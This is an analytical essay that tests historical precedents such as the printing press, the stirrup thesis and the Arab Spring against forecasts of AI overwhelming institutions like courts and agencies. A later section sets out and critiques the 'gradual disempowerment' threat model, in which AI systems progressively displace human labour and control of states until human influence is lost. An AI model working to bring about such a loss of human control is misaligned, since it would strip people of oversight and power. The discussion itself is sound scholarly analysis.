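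A longer list of cases can be biased too. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) adds writing, the Black Death, the Columbian Exchange, nuclear weapons and the internet to printing and industrialisation, and concludes that new institutions eventually absorbed every such shock. Spain's institutions did absorb the Columbian Exchange, the transfer of people, crops and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492, but Spanish conquerors destroyed the Aztec and Inca states in the process. Carvalho takes the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism as the closest precedent for the worst that AI could do. Makrehchi and Carvalho draw opposite lessons from overlapping histories, depending on whose institutions they count.

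### Lags that seem to shrink

Countries have started to use newer technologies sooner than they did older ones, but the length of the political lags depends on which event one counts as the end. The apparent fall in these lags, from millennia for farming to centuries for printing and decades for industry, therefore may not mean that the next one will last only a few years.

The estimated lag for AI depends on the end points chosen for the earlier cases, and somebody who wants a particular answer can find end points that produce it. One set of end points gives 3,400 years for farming, 192 years for printing (from Mainz to the English Civil War) and 62 years for industry (from Arkwright's first water-powered mill to the first government factory inspectors). The industrial lag is then shorter than the printing lag by a factor of 3.1, and another reduction of the same size would give AI a lag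 of 20 years. If the printing lag ends at Luther's theses instead, it is 67 years, only slightly longer than the industrial lag, and the same method gives AI 57 years. If the industrial lag also ends later, in 1870, when most of the British civil service opened its posts to competition, it is 99 years, which is longer than the 67 years for printing.

Recent lags also look short because the longer ones have not ended yet. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so nobody could have seen a political effect that takes five years to appear yet. The data on federal court delays had the same problem.

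*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the long history of arguments about acceleration. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the doubling rate of coal extraction, predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that each technology follows an S-curve, growing fast and then levelling off, but that a new one always takes over, so progress as a whole stays exponential. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks that progress as a whole also follows an S-curve and that we are near the middle of it.

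Early data cannot settle such a dispute. An exponential and an S-curve that start together can be written as

exponential = *L* e^(*kt*)

S-curve = *L* e^(*kt*) / (1 + e^(*kt*))

where *L* is the ceiling of the S-curve, *k* is the growth rate and *t* is time measured from the S-curve's midpoint. When the S-curve has reached 5% of its ceiling, the exponential is only about 5% higher, which is easily lost in the noise. By the midpoint it is twice as high, but by then the forecast is no longer of much use. S-curves are not a safe choice either. In 2005 Modis used one to predict that internet use would level off at about 72% of the population, and in the United States it is now around 92%.

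Fisher and Severini conclude that these disputes are more about the philosophy of history than about technology. People disagree over whether history has a direction, how far back to look for a pattern, and whether the pattern will hold. They argue that those who expect a transformation have more to prove, because their view requires the historical process to stay much the same while progress keeps accelerating. This is a serious problem for Hammond's historical premise, but a much smaller one for his other premises, which don't require endless acceleration and which people can check within a few years by counting lawsuits.

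### The stirrup and the Arab Spring

Part VII of *Ninety-five theses on AI* is headed "Technological transitions cause regime changes", but its thesis about history is only that the transitions featured such changes. The heading is an example of technological determinism, which explains large social changes by technology alone. Historians have argued about technological determinism for decades, and their best-known dispute concerns one of Hammond's examples.

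In 1962 the American historian Lynn White Jr. proposed that the stirrup had led to feudalism, the arrangement in which lords granted land to warriors in return for service. As Hemming explains in *The Great Stirrup Controversy*, White argued that stirrups braced a rider so that he could strike with a lance at full force. In his account, Charles Martel, who ruled the Franks, understood this in the 730s and began to shift his army from foot soldiers to cavalry. Warhorses were expensive, so Martel gave his warriors land to pay for them, and his successors spread the system across much of Europe.

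Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton replied in 1963 with a review titled "Technical Determinism". Hilton addressed White's claims about the plough, and Sawyer those about the stirrup. Sawyer objected that the stirrup made new ways of fighting possible but not inevitable, so it could not by itself explain why anybody adopted them. White had made much the same point in the book, writing that a new device "merely opens a door", but he seems to have overlooked it when he discussed Charles Martel.

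Later evidence contradicted the factual steps in White's argument. In 1970 Donald Bullough and Bernard Bachrach published extensive evidence against the thesis. Bachrach's main point, according to a 2016 course paper on MIT OpenCourseWare, was that Martel's armies made little use of stirrups. Pictures suggest that western riders adopted them at least a century after White's cavalry revolution. The Anglo-Saxons knew about stirrups but did not use them against the Normans at Hastings in 1066. Peter Connolly reconstructed a Roman cavalry saddle, and Ann Hyland tried one on her own horse. They found that its four horns held a rider firmly enough to thrust with a heavy lance without stirrups. The military historian Stephen Morillo partly reverses the causation, arguing that horsemen dominate where central government is weak, because training good infantry requires a state.

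A 2021 textbook quoted by Hemming still repeats the thesis almost unchanged. Stories in which one small object reorganises a continent are easy to remember, which is a reason to be careful with any list of them. White himself said in a 1973 address, published by the American Historical Association, that history deals with "nonrepetitive events" and that historians could not help in specific ways to assess the technologies of the day. He thought the past might still suggest questions that analysts would otherwise miss.

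Hammond's more recent example is the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in Tunisia in December 2010. In Part II of the Foundation for American Innovation series, he writes that the internet destabilised political systems worldwide and here led to "outright regime change". Protesters did use Facebook and mobile phones to organise. But Bahrain had far more internet users for its size than Libya or Yemen, and its monarchy survived with the help of Saudi troops, while the rulers of Libya and Yemen fell. NATO's air forces supported Libya's rebels. Egypt's government cut off the internet two weeks before President Hosni Mubarak resigned, and the crowds kept growing. Soldiers' actions seem to explain these outcomes better than levels of internet use do. A comparison of a few countries can't rule out that social media made the first protests larger or faster.

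Hammond's own account of China is a counterexample. He reports that China's rulers studied the revolts and spent more on internet surveillance, and that their state adapted while weaker ones faced crises. He also criticises the old American assumption that communications technology would spread democracy, because it never specified how, but his own claim has a similar gap. If the internet can help to bring down one government and strengthen another, differences between the governments must explain most of the outcome.

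### What is new about agents

Earlier technologies changed what people could do, or how many of them it took, but an agent can carry out a whole procedure while its user does something else. Someone persuaded by a pamphlet to petition Parliament still had to write the petition, whereas an agent can write it, send it and answer the reply. This difference has so far mattered less than one might expect, because the people who filed additional lawsuits and information requests mostly used chatbots for drafting and did the rest by hand. The record therefore shows the effects of easier drafting, but very little about agents that handle a case from start to finish.

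Agents are also easy to copy. A mill owner who wanted another spinning frame had to build it and find people to work it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that a human expert takes years to train and cannot be copied, while an AI system can be copied for the cost of the computing. Copying makes a sudden surge in submissions possible, but it doesn't help the receiving office reorganise, and companies took decades to reorganise around electric motors. Copying also spreads errors. Ten copies of one model may well misread a rule identically, whereas ten officials will misread it in different ways, and an appeal may catch some of their mistakes.

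The third difference favours institutions. Governments used the printing press too, but it could only publish what officials had already decided. An AI agent can make some of the decisions, or at least do the reading needed to make them. A model that helps plaintiffs draft complaints could also help a court sort them. Whether this restores the balance depends on how much the rules let judges and officials use agents.

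Carvalho adds that earlier machines replaced physical work and let people move up to work that required thought. Machines that think may leave people nothing to move up to. A few companies could also supply much of the world's mental labour, because their products are not tied to a place. He concludes that previous rounds of automation may not be the best guide to AI. If he is right, the fact that Britain kept its Parliament is not a reason to dismiss Hammond's forecast, but Hammond can't use the history of the printing press to support it either.

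### States that no longer need their citizens

Most of Hammond's mechanisms end with the state doing less, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that could work more efficiently than ever and still fail the people it is supposed to serve. They think governments serve their citizens partly because of elections and, less visibly but perhaps more importantly, because they need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and the police, and staff the offices. A ruler who needs educated workers has a reason to build schools, and one who needs soldiers cannot treat their families too badly. Relying on officials also limits a ruler, because they can refuse orders.

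AI could remove this dependence one part at a time. Workers have received around 60% of American national income for over a century. If AI does most of the work, that income will go to the AI's owners, and governments will tax their profits instead of wages. Automated surveillance and weapons will reduce the need for police and soldiers, and may let the state stop a protest before it starts. All this can happen without anyone planning it. Companies and countries that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't, so each has a reason to hand more control to AI. Elections might continue while politicians rely on AI to write and explain laws. Kulveit and colleagues believe the loss of human influence could become permanent and even end in human extinction.

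None of the three grades of effect describes this outcome well. The tax office still collects taxes and the courts still issue judgments, perhaps faster than before, but they serve different interests.

The closest existing evidence comes from rentier states, which live on oil revenue or other income that does not depend on their people's work. These states tend to be less responsive to their people. Norway is a counterexample, since it was already an established democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. This suggests that such income is more dangerous where democratic institutions are weak or new. But Norway still needs its people to work, so its example is only limited reassurance about a state that does not need human labour.

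Kulveit and colleagues cite research that traces inclusive institutions to the state's need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Britain's Reform Act of 1832 fits this explanation poorly, since it gave almost no factory workers the vote and owed more to fear of revolt. This offers little reassurance, because automated policing could remove that fear as well.

One could object that states already serve people whose labour they do not need. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. If votes are enough, citizens could keep their influence after losing their jobs. The likely reply is that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and that no government has yet been able to do without the labour of its whole population at once. Both arguments seem partly right, but no country offers a test of whether votes alone would be enough.

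Kulveit and colleagues respond at most length to the objection that institutions check one another, so a democratic state could restrain an economy that no longer needed workers. They reply that this shifts the burden to the state. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on it for their living while it depended on them for very little. It would gain power over them just as they lost influence over it. This shows that redistribution carries a risk, but not that the harm is inevitable. A constitution or broad ownership of shares in AI companies might protect people's incomes from the government of the day.

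Carvalho gives a similar account but blames economic and political elites, who no longer need workers and start to undo twentieth-century reforms such as public education. He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. Kulveit and colleagues make a stronger claim, because the process they describe needs no ill will, and their claim is therefore harder to confirm. To detect the process, they propose tracking measures such as AI's share of national income, counted separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of large corporate decisions that AI systems make. So far AI has displaced few workers outside some entry-level jobs, so we cannot tell from the cases in the table whether this process has begun.

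The argument also complicates Hammond's remedy, which is for agencies to adopt AI quickly so that they can keep up with their work. An agency that replaces its officials with AI agents may clear its backlog but lose the people who could have refused an unlawful order. Agencies could avoid this conflict by using agents for searching and sorting and keeping people involved in decisions, though they would gain less capacity.

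### What separated strain from replacement

Some institutions escaped overload because they could refuse work. Clarkesworld closed its submissions, and curl stopped paying for reports. The FCC did almost as well by giving millions of comments no weight. In each case honest contributors bore much of the burden. Federal courts and information offices don't have this option.

An institution that cannot turn work away has to add capacity. The software company did so within months by automating its code review. American information offices lost staff while their requests were rising, and only Congress can give the courts more judges, though the courts can change how they manage cases. Makrehchi suggests judging whether AI is a break with the past by whether labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. This test combines how quickly an institution gets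 into trouble with how quickly it can recover, and the second cannot be inferred from the first. Clarkesworld had to close to submissions less than three months after ChatGPT's release, but reopened about three weeks later.

Whether an institution was replaced depended mostly on whether others could bypass it and who had the power to let them. City councils brought in Protestant preachers, Parliament repealed the old laws on the woollen trade, and the Texas legislature took away Austin's power to regulate ride-hailing. In each case, a body with authority over a function moved it elsewhere. New York is a partial exception, because Uber and Lyft were setting most fares before the city had decided whether to let them.

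Overload alone did not cause a public institution to be replaced in any of these cases. Poor relief came closest, but Parliament made that change and kept relief a public duty. The conditions were derived from these cases, which is partly why they fit, and a dozen examples chosen for their interest can't establish a rule. If the conditions do hold more widely, a court with too many lawsuits and no new judges would become slower and less careful for years, and would lose its function only if a legislature or the parties sent the disputes elsewhere.
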